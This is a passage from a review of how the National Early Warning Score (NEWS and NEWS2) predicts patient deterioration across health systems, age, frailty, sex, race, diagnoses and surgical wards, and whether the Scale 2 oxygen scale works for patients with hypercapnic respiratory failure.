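The AUROC of NEWS differs by 0.064 between the best and worst of the three health systems, by at most 0.039 between racial groups, and by at most 0.021 between age bands. It varies about as much over time as it does by race, from 0.751 for admissions up to 2019 to 0.788 from 2020 on.

The AUROC of NEWS also varies within a single health system. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores over 362,926 admissions to the seven campuses of Yale New Haven Health, using the same definition of deterioration. The AUROC of NEWS ranged from 0.784 on one campus to 0.870 on another. The campus with the lowest AUROC had the oldest patients (median age 73) and the highest rates of death and transfer to intensive care. Its AUROC may have been low because its patients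 were more alike in how ill they were.

Differences in record-keeping may also contribute. In the eCARTv5 study, the health system with the lowest AUROC for NEWS seems to have recorded breathing rates less often than the others, and NEWS cannot give points for fast breathing that wasn't recorded. Missing data can't be the whole explanation, though, because the system with the highest AUROC had more gaps in its mental status records than the others.

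The one low figure in the race rows is hard to interpret. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.746 among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, almost the same as the 0.744 for everyone in the third health system. If most of these patients were treated in that system, the low figure may have more to do with its hospitals than with the patients. Churpek and colleagues pooled the three systems in their subgroup table, so a reader can't tell. The confidence interval of 0.739 to 0.753 probably also understates the uncertainty, because admissions had a median of 46 sets of measurements each, and repeated readings from one patient aren't independent.

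Churpek and colleagues give only the AUROC for each group. They report results at the thresholds staff use only for all patients combined. A score of 5 or more had a sensitivity of 49.7% and a PPV of 5.4%, and a score of 7 or more had a sensitivity of 28.0% and a PPV of 9.9%. They don't report how these figures differ between men and women or between Black and White patients, or whether a score of 5 carries the same risk in each group. They also couldn't separate unexpected transfers to intensive care from planned ones.

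AgileMD, the company that obtained FDA clearance for eCART, is among the affiliations listed in both this study and the Yale study. The company has an interest in NEWS looking weaker than eCART, and in eCART looking fair across patient groups. It has no obvious interest in how NEWS performs in women compared with men, so the conflict matters less for this comparison than for the study's main claim.

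### Patients over 80

An age band that starts at 79 groups people of 80 with people of 97. Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) looked within that band in *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*. They calculated scores from the vital signs recorded on arrival for 50,645 patients who came to one emergency department in Rome between 2015 and 2024. They excluded patients with injuries, and those who died or went to intensive care within the first hour, because staff can tell that such patients are ill without a score. Of the patients included, 1,233 (2.4%) died or went to intensive care within 24 hours.

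NEWS had an AUROC of 0.782, the highest of the five scores tested. When the AUROC was recalculated in a five-year age window that moved up one year at a time, the AUROC of NEWS fell as age rose, most sharply past 90. The Rapid Emergency Medicine Score (REMS), which gives points for age, had a lower overall AUROC of 0.752, but its AUROC rose with age and was the highest of the five in patients over 94.

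Counting age can't explain how REMS improved in the very old. Its points for age stop rising at 74, so every patient in the study got the same number, which can't affect how patients are ranked. Covino and colleagues point instead to the detail with which REMS grades vital signs. REMS uses the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 to 15, while NEWS records only whether a patient is alert. When the researchers fitted a machine learning model to patients aged 80–86 and to those aged 87 and over, the coma scale, extra oxygen and systolic blood pressure contributed more to the predictions in the older group.

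REMS also raised fewer false alarms. At cut-offs that gave each score a PPV of at least 10%, NEWS identified 41.5% of the patients who deteriorated, with a PPV of 10.1%, while REMS identified 33.9%, with a PPV of 15.2%. Over the ten years, NEWS would have identified about 90 more deteriorating patients than REMS, but it would also have triggered about 2,300 more alerts.

The Roman figures seem to conflict with the American ones, where NEWS performed best in the oldest group. But the American study used repeated measurements from ward patients throughout their stay, while the Roman study used a single set taken on arrival. The oldest American group, 79 and over, also contains many more people in their eighties than in their late nineties, so a decline in performance past 90 would barely affect its average.

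Two studies of patients already referred to a rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to a ward in an emergency, do little to settle whether NEWS works equally well at all ages. *Predicting severe outcomes using national early warning score (NEWS)* covers 2,814 calls to such teams and found that NEWS predicted no better or worse in patients aged 80 and over than in younger ones. In *Exploring the impact of age on the predictive power*, Thorén, Andersson Franko and colleagues (2024) followed 830 patients in 24 Swedish hospitals and found that NEWS2 seemed to work best at ages 45–54. Their patients had a median score of 9, and differences between age groups are hard to detect when patients are so uniformly ill.

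### The same total, a different risk

Covino and colleagues also checked calibration, but they estimated the risk for each score from the same patients over 80, so their result can't show whether a NEWS of 5 carries the same risk at 85 as at 45. Candel, Nissen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score*. They estimated the risk of dying in hospital for each NEWS from 95,553 adults of all ages in three Dutch emergency departments, then compared predicted with actual deaths in three age bands. They repeated the check in 14,809 patients from two Danish hospitals. In the table, an intercept above zero means more patients died than predicted, and one below zero means fewer did.

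| Age | AUROC, Dutch patients | Intercept, Dutch patients | AUROC, Danish patients | Intercept, Danish patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–65 | 0.87 | −0.68 | 0.82 | −1.05 |
| 66–80 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Over 80 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

In the Danish data, NEWS discriminated equally well in patients aged 66–80 and those over 80, with an AUROC of 0.78 in both groups. But it underestimated the risk of death in both, and by much more in the over-80s. If the calibration intercepts are read as shifts in the log odds of death, the odds of dying were about 1.5 times the predicted odds at 66–80, 2.6 times over 80, and about a third of the predicted odds at 18–65.

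A 40-year-old and an 85-year-old who both score 4 get the same response under NEWS, although the older patient is on average several times more likely to die in hospital. This difference in risk at the same score is the clearest evidence that NEWS doesn't predict equally well for everyone, and most of it would not show up in the AUROC alone.

How much this age difference should worry ward staff depends on the prediction window. Candel and colleagues counted every death up to discharge, but an old person may die three weeks after admission of something an urgent visit on the first night wouldn't have changed. Thorén and colleagues found some support for this distinction. When they added age to NEWS2, the AUROC for death within 30 days rose from 0.66 to 0.70, but the rise for death within 24 hours, from 0.69 to 0.72, could have been chance. Only 50 of their patients died within 24 hours, however,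 so the study could easily have missed a real effect. For the intermediate window of seven days, *One Score Fits All?* (Maccauro, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 studies of older emergency patients, describes a study of 19,123 patients in which those aged 80 and over died more often than those aged 16–59 with similar scores.

### Why vital signs may mislead in old age

Maccauro and colleagues collect several explanations, most of which involve one of two effects of ageing. Old age can blunt the body's response to illness, so that a seriously ill patient has a normal temperature or a pulse that hardly rises. It can also change what is normal for the patient. Many older people have chronic high blood pressure, and someone whose systolic pressure is usually 170 may be in trouble at 125, which scores no points. Stiffer lungs may also make an old person breathe faster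 all the time, and so score points while well.

The Roman patients fit the first part of this pattern. Among those who deteriorated, meaning they died or went to intensive care within a day, the median temperature was 36.5°C, the same as in those who didn't, and the median systolic pressure was 120 mmHg. At least half of them therefore scored no points for blood pressure, and at least a quarter had a total NEWS of 3 or less. Without a younger group from the same hospital, we can't tell how much of this is specific to old age. Maccauro and colleagues report that adding a drop of more than 7 mmHg from the patient's usual blood pressure improved NEWS2 only marginally.

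Doctors' decisions are a third possible explanation. A score predicts "death or intensive care", and doctors admit fewer very old people to intensive care. A 93-year-old who becomes very ill but stays on the ward and survives is counted as not having deteriorated, while an equally ill 60-year-old who is admitted to intensive care is counted as having deteriorated. Covino and colleagues accept that the link between vital signs and outcomes in the oldest patients may partly reflect how intensively doctors treat them.

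### Frailty

Two 80-year-olds can differ more in health than a 60-year-old and a 75-year-old. The Clinical Frailty Scale captures some of this difference by rating people from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), mainly by how much help they need in daily life. Rønningen, Walle-Hansen and colleagues (*Impact of frailty on the performance of the National Early Warning Score*, 2023) used it to group 412 patients with COVID-19 in a Norwegian hospital, 70 of whom were 65 or over and frail.

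On arrival, 44% of the frail patients and 43% of the others had a NEWS2 of 5 or more, the threshold for urgent review. But 26% of the frail patients died in hospital, compared with 6% of the others. A score of 5 or more identified 11 of the 18 frail patients who died (61% sensitivity) and 18 of the 21 others who died (86%), while specificity was about 60% in both groups. The AUROC was 0.61 for frail patients and 0.73 for the others. Among frail patients who scored below 5, 18% died, compared with 12% of the others who scored 5 or more.

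Unequal event rates alone can produce that last reversal, but they don't explain the gap in sensitivity, which may come from differences in symptoms. Frail patients who died had needed oxygen less often and been newly confused more often. Low saturation with extra oxygen can add 5 points, while confusion adds only 3, so a patient who becomes ill without becoming breathless is less likely to reach the threshold.

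The numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in frail patients runs from 36% to 83%. The frail patients were also much older, with a median age of 81 against 53. Rønningen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of frailty and age by looking at 93 patients aged 65 or over without frailty, in whom NEWS2 did about as well as in younger patients. This suggests that frailty affects NEWS2's performance more than age does, although these 93 patients were still younger than the frail group.

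Outside COVID-19, *National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) and 3-level triage scale* (Kemp, Alakare and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,711 visits by frail patients aged 75 and over to a Finnish emergency department. NEWS2 had an AUROC of 0.70 for death within 30 days. The median score was 1, and no patients went to intensive care, perhaps partly because many had care plans that ruled it out. Nurses filled in the frailty form for only 55% of eligible visits. Maccauro and colleagues compare the 0.70 with an AUROC of 0.88 in younger patients, but Kemp and colleagues enrolled nobody under 75, so the higher figure must come from other patients. It is plausible that frailty weakens NEWS, but the direct comparison comes only from those 70 Norwegian patients.

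### Men and women

The American AUROCs for men and women are close, but false alarm rates could still differ. In *Cross-sectional centiles of blood pressure by age and sex*, an analysis of records from four hospitals, younger women were much more likely than any other group to meet the blood pressure criteria for early warning alerts in the 24 hours before discharge. Because these women were about to go home, most of their low readings were probably normal for them. Since NEWS gives points for low systolic pressure, a healthy young woman may start closer to a score of 5 than a man of the same age.

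An AUROC calculated among young women wouldn't reveal such a head start, and comparing men and women of all ages would also dilute the effect. Churpek and colleagues report results by age and by sex but not by both together, so their table doesn't show whether the head start exists.

*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found that SOFA-2, a different score that measures organ failure in intensive care, had an AUROC of 0.77 in both men and women. However, it slightly overestimated deaths in men and slightly underestimated them in women. The calibration intercepts were −0.09 for men and 0.12 for women, far smaller than those for age in the Dutch and Danish data.

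### Race, ethnicity and deprivation

Almost all the evidence on NEWS and race comes from the American AUROCs, which offer some reassurance for Black and Asian patients. There is no comparable evidence on the thresholds. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* reports statistically significant racial bias in the Modified Early Warning Score, an older and simpler chart, on a measure that compares sensitivity between groups. The paper also promotes a new algorithm as the unbiased alternative. Its finding about bias doesn't carry over to NEWS, which uses different measurements and weights.

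No published study seems to have tested the accuracy of NEWS by ethnic group in the UK. The nearest evidence is *Clinical Characteristics and Predictors of Outcomes of Hospitalized Patients*, a study of COVID-19 in a London hospital trust. Black patients there had 1.85 times the odds of death of White patients with the same age, sex, other illnesses and NEWS2 on admission. NEWS2 may have understated their risk, but the confidence interval runs from 1.06 to 3.24, and the odds ratio was already 1.69 without adjusting for NEWS2, so most of the difference has some other source.

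In a larger British dataset, *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* found the opposite pattern for different scores. Two scores designed for COVID-19 ranked patients slightly better in every non-White group than in the White group. Among Black patients, however, the score for deterioration tended to predict more events than occurred. Neither result shows which way NEWS would err, if at all. Pulse oximeters that read less accurately on darker skin are one possible source of error, and they would affect any score that uses SpO2.

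No study appears to have compared the accuracy of NEWS between patients from poorer and richer areas, although English hospitals hold the postcodes needed to look up the official deprivation index.

### What similar AUROCs allow us to call equal

The American data suggest that, on hospital wards, NEWS ranks patients by risk about as well among women as among men, among Black patients as among White patients, and among older patients as among younger ones. They don't show that a threshold of 5 catches the same share of deteriorating patients in each group, or that an alert means the same thing across groups.

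A score can have a higher AUROC in one group of patients than in another and still detect a smaller share of that group's deteriorations at a given threshold. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, tested the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine learning score built into a widely used record system, on 13,737 patients in eight hospitals in the American Midwest. Its AUROC was higher among American Indian and Alaska Native patients than among White patients, but at the same threshold its sensitivity was only 0.64 times as high. The figures for American Indian and Alaska Native patients depend on only 33 deteriorations, so the 0.64 is rough. The pattern was clearer in patients under 60, for whom the AUROC was slightly higher than for older patients, the sensitivity 0.56 times as high and the PPV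 1.56 times as high. A smaller share of the younger patients who deteriorated reached the threshold, but a larger share of those who reached it deteriorated.

The Dutch and Danish intercepts show that NEWS does not predict death in hospital equally well across age groups. Whether it works equally well across sex and race is an open question, but the data to answer it exist. Churpek and colleagues published the rate of deterioration at each NEWS total for their patients as a whole. The same rates for men and women, and for each racial group, would show whether a score of 5 carries the same risk for all of them.

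## Does the same score mean the same risk in every illness?

In the large American comparison, the AUROC of NEWS was fairly similar across types of care and illness, but a score of 2 could still mean a very low risk of death in one illness and a high risk in another. Checking this requires comparing death rates between illnesses among patients with similar scores.

In *The variable relationship between the National Early Warning Score on admission*, Holland, Kellett and colleagues (2025) studied 122,321 emergency admissions to one English teaching hospital between 2014 and 2022. They separated patients whose first NEWS on the emergency assessment unit was below 3 from those who scored 3 or more. They sorted the main diagnoses recorded at death or discharge into 80 groups, which covered 86% of admissions.

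Across the whole hospital, 15% of patients scored 3 or more, and their odds of dying before discharge were 8 times those of the others. The death rates for particular diagnoses were very different:

- Among patients with chest pain, 0.1% of those who scored below 3 died in hospital, and 3.9% of those who scored 3 or more.
- After an opiate overdose, the figures were 0.2% and 7.7%.
- In chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, they were 1.9% and 35.6%.
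- Some patients remained in danger with a score below 3. In that band 6.2% of patients with acute kidney injury died, 12.1% of those with bleeding inside the skull, and 13.7% of those with aspiration pneumonia, a lung infection caused by inhaling food or vomit.

A patient with aspiration pneumonia and a low score was about three and a half times as likely to die in hospital as a patient with chest pain and a high score. A single table of the risk of dying in hospital at each score would therefore be poorly calibrated, greatly overstating the danger for some diagnoses and understating it for others.

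Holland and colleagues put more weight on the ratio between the odds of death in high and low scorers with the same diagnosis. It ranged from 2.4 in delirium to 105 in disease of the pericardium, the sac around the heart, and in 24 of the 80 groups the difference between the bands was not significant. These ratios show how steeply risk rises with the score, which is closer to discrimination. The highest ratios are unstable, because a ratio becomes very large when almost no low scorers die. The low ratio in delirium may partly come from the scoring. NEWS2 gives 3 points for new confusion, so delirium alone can put a patient in the upper band.

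### What the two bands and the final diagnosis hide

A band of "3 or more" runs from 3 to 20, so its death rate, like a PPV, depends on how patients are spread within it. Holland and colleagues don't give death rates for single totals, so some of the variation among high scorers may come from differences in that spread. This matters less among low scorers, whose totals can only be 0, 1 or 2, and it could hardly produce a gap as wide as the one between 0.1% and 13.7%.

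The figure for COPD needs particular care. Holland and colleagues don't seem to count COPD among the 17 diagnoses with above-average mortality, so its overall death rate was probably not much higher than the hospital's 4.3%. With rates of 1.9% and 35.6% in the two bands, an overall rate of 4.3% would mean that only about 7% of COPD patients scored 3 or more. That is about half the share in the hospital as a whole, which is surprising for a disease that often lowers oxygen saturation. The choice of oxygen scale may matter here. It also affects discrimination. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* found that NEWS ranked patients at risk of hypercapnic respiratory failure slightly better than NEWS2 did.

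Another problem is that hospital staff assigned the diagnoses at the end of the stay, so a patient may not have had the diagnosed illness on arrival. About a third of the patients with a final diagnosis of respiratory failure had scored below 3 on arrival, and Holland and colleagues think these patients almost certainly came in with something else. Some of the patients with aspiration pneumonia may also have inhaled food or vomit several days after a low first score. Their deaths would then be weak evidence of the risk for someone who arrives with aspiration pneumonia and a low score.

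Chest pain probably has the opposite bias. It tends to remain the final diagnosis when doctors have found no more serious cause. If the pain turns out to be a heart attack, the patient's risk is counted in another group. A doctor first seeing someone with chest pain and a score of 1 doesn't yet know which group the patient will end up in, so the 0.1% would be falsely reassuring.

Holland and colleagues tried to choose patient groups that a doctor could recognize within a few hours of arrival, but they had no record of admission diagnoses to test this against. Their results come from one hospital and exclude the 27% of emergency admissions with no recorded NEWS.

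### Deaths tonight and deaths next week

The most alarming number in the study is that 45% of all hospital deaths occurred in patients who had scored below 3 on admission. But NEWS is meant to warn of deterioration within 24 hours, and most of these patients died much later. The counts that Holland and colleagues give make it possible to compare the two periods:

| | NEWS below 3 | NEWS 3 or more |
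|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 103,828 | 18,493 |
| Died within 24 hours of admission | 44 (0.04%) | 314 (1.7%) |
| Died at any time before discharge | 2,381 (2.3%) | about 2,900 (16%) |

Low scorers made up 45% of all deaths but only 12% of deaths in the first 24 hours. High scorers were about 40 times as likely as low scorers to die within a day and about 7 times as likely to die before discharge. About 7% of deaths came within the first 24 hours, and half of the patients who died had been in hospital for almost nine days or longer. Nurses would have repeated the measurements many times by then, and many of these patients probably had a high score before they died.

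For the 24-hour result, Holland and colleagues instead count only the 41,916 patients who had died or gone home within a day. Of the 38,972 who scored below 3, 44 died, compared with 314 of the 2,944 who scored 3 or higher, an odds ratio of 106. The comparison leaves out patients who were alive and still in hospital after 24 hours. High scorers seldom go home within a day, so this exclusion raises their death rate from 1.7% to 10.7%. With all admissions included, the odds ratio is about 41, which is still very large.

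A 2022 review of 121 studies by Holland and Kellett, two of the same researchers, supports the distinction between the two periods. They found a mean AUROC of 0.897 for NEWS when the outcome was death within 24 hours, but judged its predictions beyond that unreliable. Adapt Research's *Vital Sign Charts & Early Warning Systems* (2024), a literature review for New Zealand's health quality commission, summarizes their results.

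So the prediction window explains most of the 45%. It is much less clear whether it also explains the differences between diagnoses, because Holland and colleagues don't report 24-hour deaths by score within each diagnosis. Pneumonia and sepsis accounted for 51% of deaths in the first day but less than a quarter of admissions. The event rate therefore varies by diagnosis even over 24 hours, but this doesn't show that the same score carries a different 24-hour risk in different diagnoses. Even with the missing figures, the study would have been too small to answer that question, since there were only 44 early deaths among low scorers, spread over 80 diagnoses and many rarer ones.

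Death later in the stay still matters if staff use the first score to decide who can avoid admission. NHS England has proposed using a NEWS below 4 to identify patients whom emergency departments could send to same-day care. Holland and colleagues object that some patients are stable on arrival and die later, and that a doctor who considers the diagnosis could recognize many of them. The threshold would wrongly class a patient with bleeding inside the skull and a score of 1 as suitable for same-day care, even if she is unlikely to die that night.

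### Surgical and medical patients over 24 hours

*Comparison of the National Early Warning Score in non-elective medical and surgical patients* (Kovacs, Jarvis and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to testing calibration over the right period. It used electronic records from Portsmouth's hospitals between 2011 and 2013, covering 20,626 emergency admissions to surgical specialties and 48,748 to medical ones, with an average of about 25 sets of vital signs each. It defined deterioration as death, cardiac arrest or unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours of a set of vital signs.

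The AUROC was 0.874 in both groups. At the thresholds that staff use, though, the same score worked quite differently:

| Patients and threshold | Sets at or above the threshold | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical, 4 | 11.0% | 70.9% | 5.8% |
| Surgical, 5 | 6.1% | 60.6% | 9.0% |
| Medical, 5 | 12.3% | 70.2% | 6.5% |
| Surgical, 7 | 1.8% | 36.9% | 18.7% |
| Medical, 7 | 4.4% | 48.7% | 12.6% |

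A threshold of 5 caught 70% of deteriorations in medical patients and 61% in surgical patients. The event rates were nearly the same, at 1.1% and 0.9% of sets of measurements, so they can't account for the gap. Surgical patients had lower scores on average (1.5 against 2.0), and fewer of those who were about to deteriorate reached 5. Surgical teams therefore got half as many alerts for the same number of measurements, though a larger share of those alerts were true.

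The published tables also allow a rough calculation of the risk at single scores, which avoids the problem of wide bands. At a score of 3, the chance of deterioration within 24 hours was just under 1% in both surgical and medical patients. At 5 it was about 3.6% in surgical patients and 2.4% in medical patients, and at 7 it was about 11% and 6%. Above the lowest scores, the same score therefore meant a higher risk in surgical patients, about 1.5 times as high at the threshold for urgent review.

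Kovacs and colleagues found that surgical patients were more likely than medical patients with the same score to go to intensive care, but no more likely to die or have a cardiac arrest. Among admissions in which the patient deteriorated, unplanned intensive care was the first event in 365 of 709 surgical admissions (51%) and 505 of 2,769 medical ones (18%). The surgical patients were about 11 years younger on average, and doctors may have been more willing to send them to intensive care. Part of the difference in measured risk may therefore reflect how doctors allocate intensive care beds, a problem that also arises in patients over 80.

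Kovacs and colleagues observe that a NEWS threshold of 4 in surgical patients would give about the same workload and sensitivity as a threshold of 5 in medical patients. They consider it too early to recommend using 4 for surgical patients, because they had not accounted for age or sex and didn't know which patients had had an operation.

The AUROCs were equal when the researchers used every set of vital signs, which meant that patients with longer stays contributed more sets. When they picked one set at random from each stay, the AUROC was 0.848 in surgical patients and 0.888 in medical patients, a statistically significant difference. Their summary that NEWS works at least as well in surgical patients as in medical ones is based on the first method. Two of the researchers had helped the Royal College of Physicians develop or test NEWS.

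### Rankings of illnesses by AUROC

Most studies of particular illnesses report only discrimination. A 2021 systematic review by Alhmoud and colleagues covered 103 studies from 2006 to 2019 of early warning scores in general, not just NEWS. According to Adapt Research's summary, the AUROC for death averaged 0.74 in medical settings, 0.75 in respiratory disease and 0.80 in surgical settings. It was highest in studies of heart disease (0.93), stroke (0.88) and kidney disease (0.87). The scores did less well in blood diseases, cancer and diseases of the gut, and AUROCs from emergency departments ranged from 0.56 to 0.91.

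The figures are too unstable to show in which illnesses a score can be trusted. The studies differed in their scores, outcomes and case mix, and most had a significant risk of bias. Alhmoud and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend early warning scores for every disease and setting, although the scores could perform well in general medical and emergency care.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination of the National Early Warning Score*, studied 3,168 patients at a Beijing emergency department with a confirmed heart attack, a blood clot in the lungs, or a tear or dangerous swelling of the aorta, the body's main artery. Of these, 129 died in hospital. NEWS on arrival had an AUROC of 0.750, far below the 0.93 in the review but well above the 0.584 for China's four-level triage system.

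Several things could have lowered the AUROC in Beijing. The outcome was death at any point in the stay. All the patients had dangerous conditions, so the sample lacked people with minor complaints, who are easier to tell apart from those who die. The hospital didn't record who was receiving oxygen, so nobody got the 2 points for it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that much of the danger in these conditions depends on things NEWS doesn't measure, such as the size of a clot or how far a tear in the aorta extends. A patient can have nearly normal vital signs until the aorta ruptures.

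Liu and colleagues chose a cut-off of 3 because it worked best in their own data. Its sensitivity was 68%, so about 41 of the 129 patients who died had scored below 3 on arrival. Like the English figures, this includes deaths well after the first day, so it doesn't show that NEWS would have missed these patients on the ward.

### The best score in a group can still be a poor one

*Evaluating the performance of the National Early Warning Score in different diagnostic groups* (Price, Prytherch and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favourable result for NEWS across illnesses. It compared NEWS2 with 36 other early warning scores in 123 groups of patients, and NEWS2 matched or beat all of them in 120 groups. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to improve the score, cites this result as support for continuing to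 use NEWS2 in all kinds of patients.

The comparison is useful to a hospital considering whether its cancer wards or stroke unit need a different chart. In nearly every group Price and colleagues examined, switching to one of the other 36 scores would not have improved performance. But the 120 wins come from comparing NEWS2 with the other scores within each group, not from comparing one group with another.

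NEWS2 could outperform every rival score in two illnesses and still rank patients far less well in one of them. For example, its AUROC might be 0.90 in the first illness, against 0.88 for the best rival, but 0.70 in the second, against 0.68. The rival scores mostly use the same vital signs, so if an illness kills without disturbing those signs early on, all the scores are likely to perform poorly.

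*Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, which tested five scores in American hospitals in 2020, found that NEWS ranked patients with suspected infection by risk more accurately than the other four. In patients without suspected infection, all five scores predicted transfer to intensive care or death poorly, and NEWS had an AUROC of only 0.65 in California and 0.62 in Illinois.

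*Predicting ICU admission and death in the Emergency Department* (2023) likewise found NEWS to be the most accurate of six scores for death or intensive care admission within 24 hours of arrival. But 359 of these events (18.5%) happened to patients who had scored 0 or 1. NEWS was built to predict events within 24 hours, so late deaths can't explain these low scores.

Outperforming other charts within a patient group also doesn't show that a score is well calibrated. NEWS could rank patients better than any other chart in both back pain and aspiration pneumonia, and a score of 2 would still carry very different risks of dying in hospital in the two illnesses. Price and colleagues' result gives a hospital good reason to keep NEWS2 rather than the other charts, but no reason to expect a threshold of 5 to catch the same share of deteriorating patients on every ward. In Portsmouth, the surgical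 wards would have needed a threshold of 4 to catch the same share.

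## Does NEWS2's second oxygen scale work for patients with chronic lung disease?

Patients with hypercapnic respiratory failure are the only group of adults with their own points on the NEWS2 chart. Staff score their SpO2 on Scale 2. In the studies so far, Scale 2 reduces needless alerts for these patients but also flags fewer of the measurements taken in the last day before a death. Its main purpose is to stop staff giving too much oxygen, and nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

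### Why a higher reading can be worse

COPD is the most common cause of hypercapnic respiratory failure, in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Severe obesity, chest wall deformities, and diseases of the nerves and muscles can also cause it. Some people with severe COPD live with an SpO2 of 88–92%, which would be worrying in most adults. Too much oxygen can raise their carbon dioxide further and make them seriously ill, so doctors aim to keep their SpO2 within that range.

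The 2012 chart gave a patient like this 3 points for a saturation of 91% or below and 2 points for receiving oxygen. Her saturation could be where her doctors wanted it and she would still score 5, the threshold for an urgent review. The Royal College of Physicians accepted that a review might be justified the first time. But once a doctor had confirmed that the lower range was right for her, staff had no way to reset the scoring on the chart, so she kept triggering alerts. Staff could also lower her score from 5 to 2 by turning up the oxygen until her saturation reached 96%.

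Good evidence suggests that too much oxygen harms patients with COPD. *Comparison of early warning scores in patients with COPD exacerbation* (Echevarria, Steer and Bourke, 2019) cites a randomized trial in which fewer patients with a suspected flare-up died when ambulance crews aimed for an oxygen saturation of 88–92%. *Some DECAF and a few PEARLs* (2021), a set of slides from the regional NHS body Health Innovation NENC, reports that 598 of 1,027 patients receiving oxygen for a flare-up in six UK hospitals had a saturation above 92% on admission. Compared with patients at 88–92%, there was about one extra death in hospital for every 12 patients at 97% or more, and one for every 32 at 93–96%. The groups may have differed in other ways, but these results are consistent with the trial.

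NEWS may also have overstated the risk in COPD. Bilben, Grandal and Søvik (2016), in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) as an emergency department predictor*, followed 246 patients who arrived breathless at a Norwegian hospital, 71 of whom had COPD. Among patients with the same age, NEWS and general health before the illness, those with COPD had about three times the odds of being alive after 90 days as those without it. The confidence interval is wide (1.3 to 8.1) because only 42 patients died, and 90 days is much longer than the 24 hours NEWS is meant to cover. COPD seems to have less effect on how well NEWS ranks patients. In the large American comparison, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.757 in patients with COPD and 0.766 overall.

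### What Scale 2 changes

The table shows the points a patient gets for saturation on each scale. The columns for patients on oxygen include the 2 points added for receiving oxygen.

| SpO2 | On air, Scale 1 | On air, Scale 2 | On oxygen, Scale 1 | On oxygen, Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% or less | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 84–85% | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 86–87% | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 88–91% | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
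| 92% | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 93% | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 94% | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 95% | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 96% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 97% or more | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

For a patient on oxygen, Scale 2 gives the fewest points at an oxygen saturation of 88–92% and more points above or below that range. A patient with hypercapnic respiratory failure whose saturation reaches 97% on oxygen scores 5, enough to trigger an urgent review, even if everything else is normal.

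On the second scale, a patient breathing air scores 0 for any saturation of 88% or higher, because there is no supplemental oxygen to turn down. Someone whose usual saturation is 95% can therefore fall to 88% without gaining a point. Such patients may be common. In *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues found that 77% of patients with documented hypercapnic respiratory failure had at least one reading above 92% on air.

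Scale 2 requires a blood gas test confirming high carbon dioxide and a clinician's decision to use the scale. The Royal College of Physicians accepts a test from an earlier admission, and it tells staff to record the decision in the notes and cross out the scale they are not using. Patients without a confirming test stay on Scale 1, including people with COPD and normal carbon dioxide. According to Health Innovation NENC, 34% of patients admitted with a COPD flare-up have confirmed high carbon dioxide, so about two-thirds should stay on Scale 1.

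The earlier patient with an SpO2 of 90% on air scored 6 on Scale 1 and needed an urgent review. On Scale 2, the same saturation scores 0 instead of 3, which lowers the total to 3. This puts the patient in the low band, where a registered nurse decides whether to call anyone and the next measurements can be taken four to six hours later.

If the nurse then gives oxygen and the saturation reaches 95%, the total stays at 6 on Scale 1 but rises to 7 on Scale 2, which calls for an emergency assessment. Often the right response is to turn the oxygen down, and Echevarria and colleagues suggest doing this before calling a doctor.

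### Deaths within 24 hours

The largest test of Scale 2 used 251,266 admissions to five hospitals in Oxford and Portsmouth. Pimentel and colleagues calculated NEWS and NEWS2 for 6.2 million sets of vital signs and checked whether the patient died in hospital within 24 hours of each set. They used Oxford's oxygen prescriptions to identify 1,394 admissions with documented hypercapnic respiratory failure. They classed 48,898 admissions, some of them also in the first group, as at risk of it because of diagnosis codes for COPD, other chronic lung diseases, obesity, or respiratory failure combined with certain muscle, chest wall or sleep disorders.

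| Patients | Score | AUROC | Sensitivity at 5 | Specificity at 5 | PPV at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented failure | NEWS | 0.862 | 90.7% | 57.8% | 2.5% |
| | NEWS2 | 0.841 | 80.9% | 68.8% | 3.0% |
| At risk | NEWS | 0.881 | 78.5% | 82.4% | 3.2% |
| | NEWS2 | 0.860 | 73.2% | 80.6% | 2.7% |
| Not at risk | NEWS | 0.910 | 72.0% | 93.6% | 5.0% |
| | NEWS2 | 0.891 | 73.5% | 87.4% | 2.7% |

NEWS2 ranked patients slightly less well than NEWS in every group. In the at-risk group it also had lower sensitivity and a lower PPV at a threshold of 5, so it offered no advantage. But this doesn't test Scale 2 as the College intended, because Pimentel and colleagues applied it to everyone in the at-risk group, including people whose only risk factor was obesity. The College reserves it for patients with confirmed hypercapnic respiratory failure.

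The 1,394 admissions with documented hypercapnic respiratory failure are a fairer test, and they show that the problem with Scale 1 was false alarms rather than missed deaths. In these patients, a NEWS of 5 flagged 91% of the sets of measurements that came before a death, compared with 72% in patients not at risk. It also flagged 42% of the sets that did not, compared with 6% in patients not at risk.

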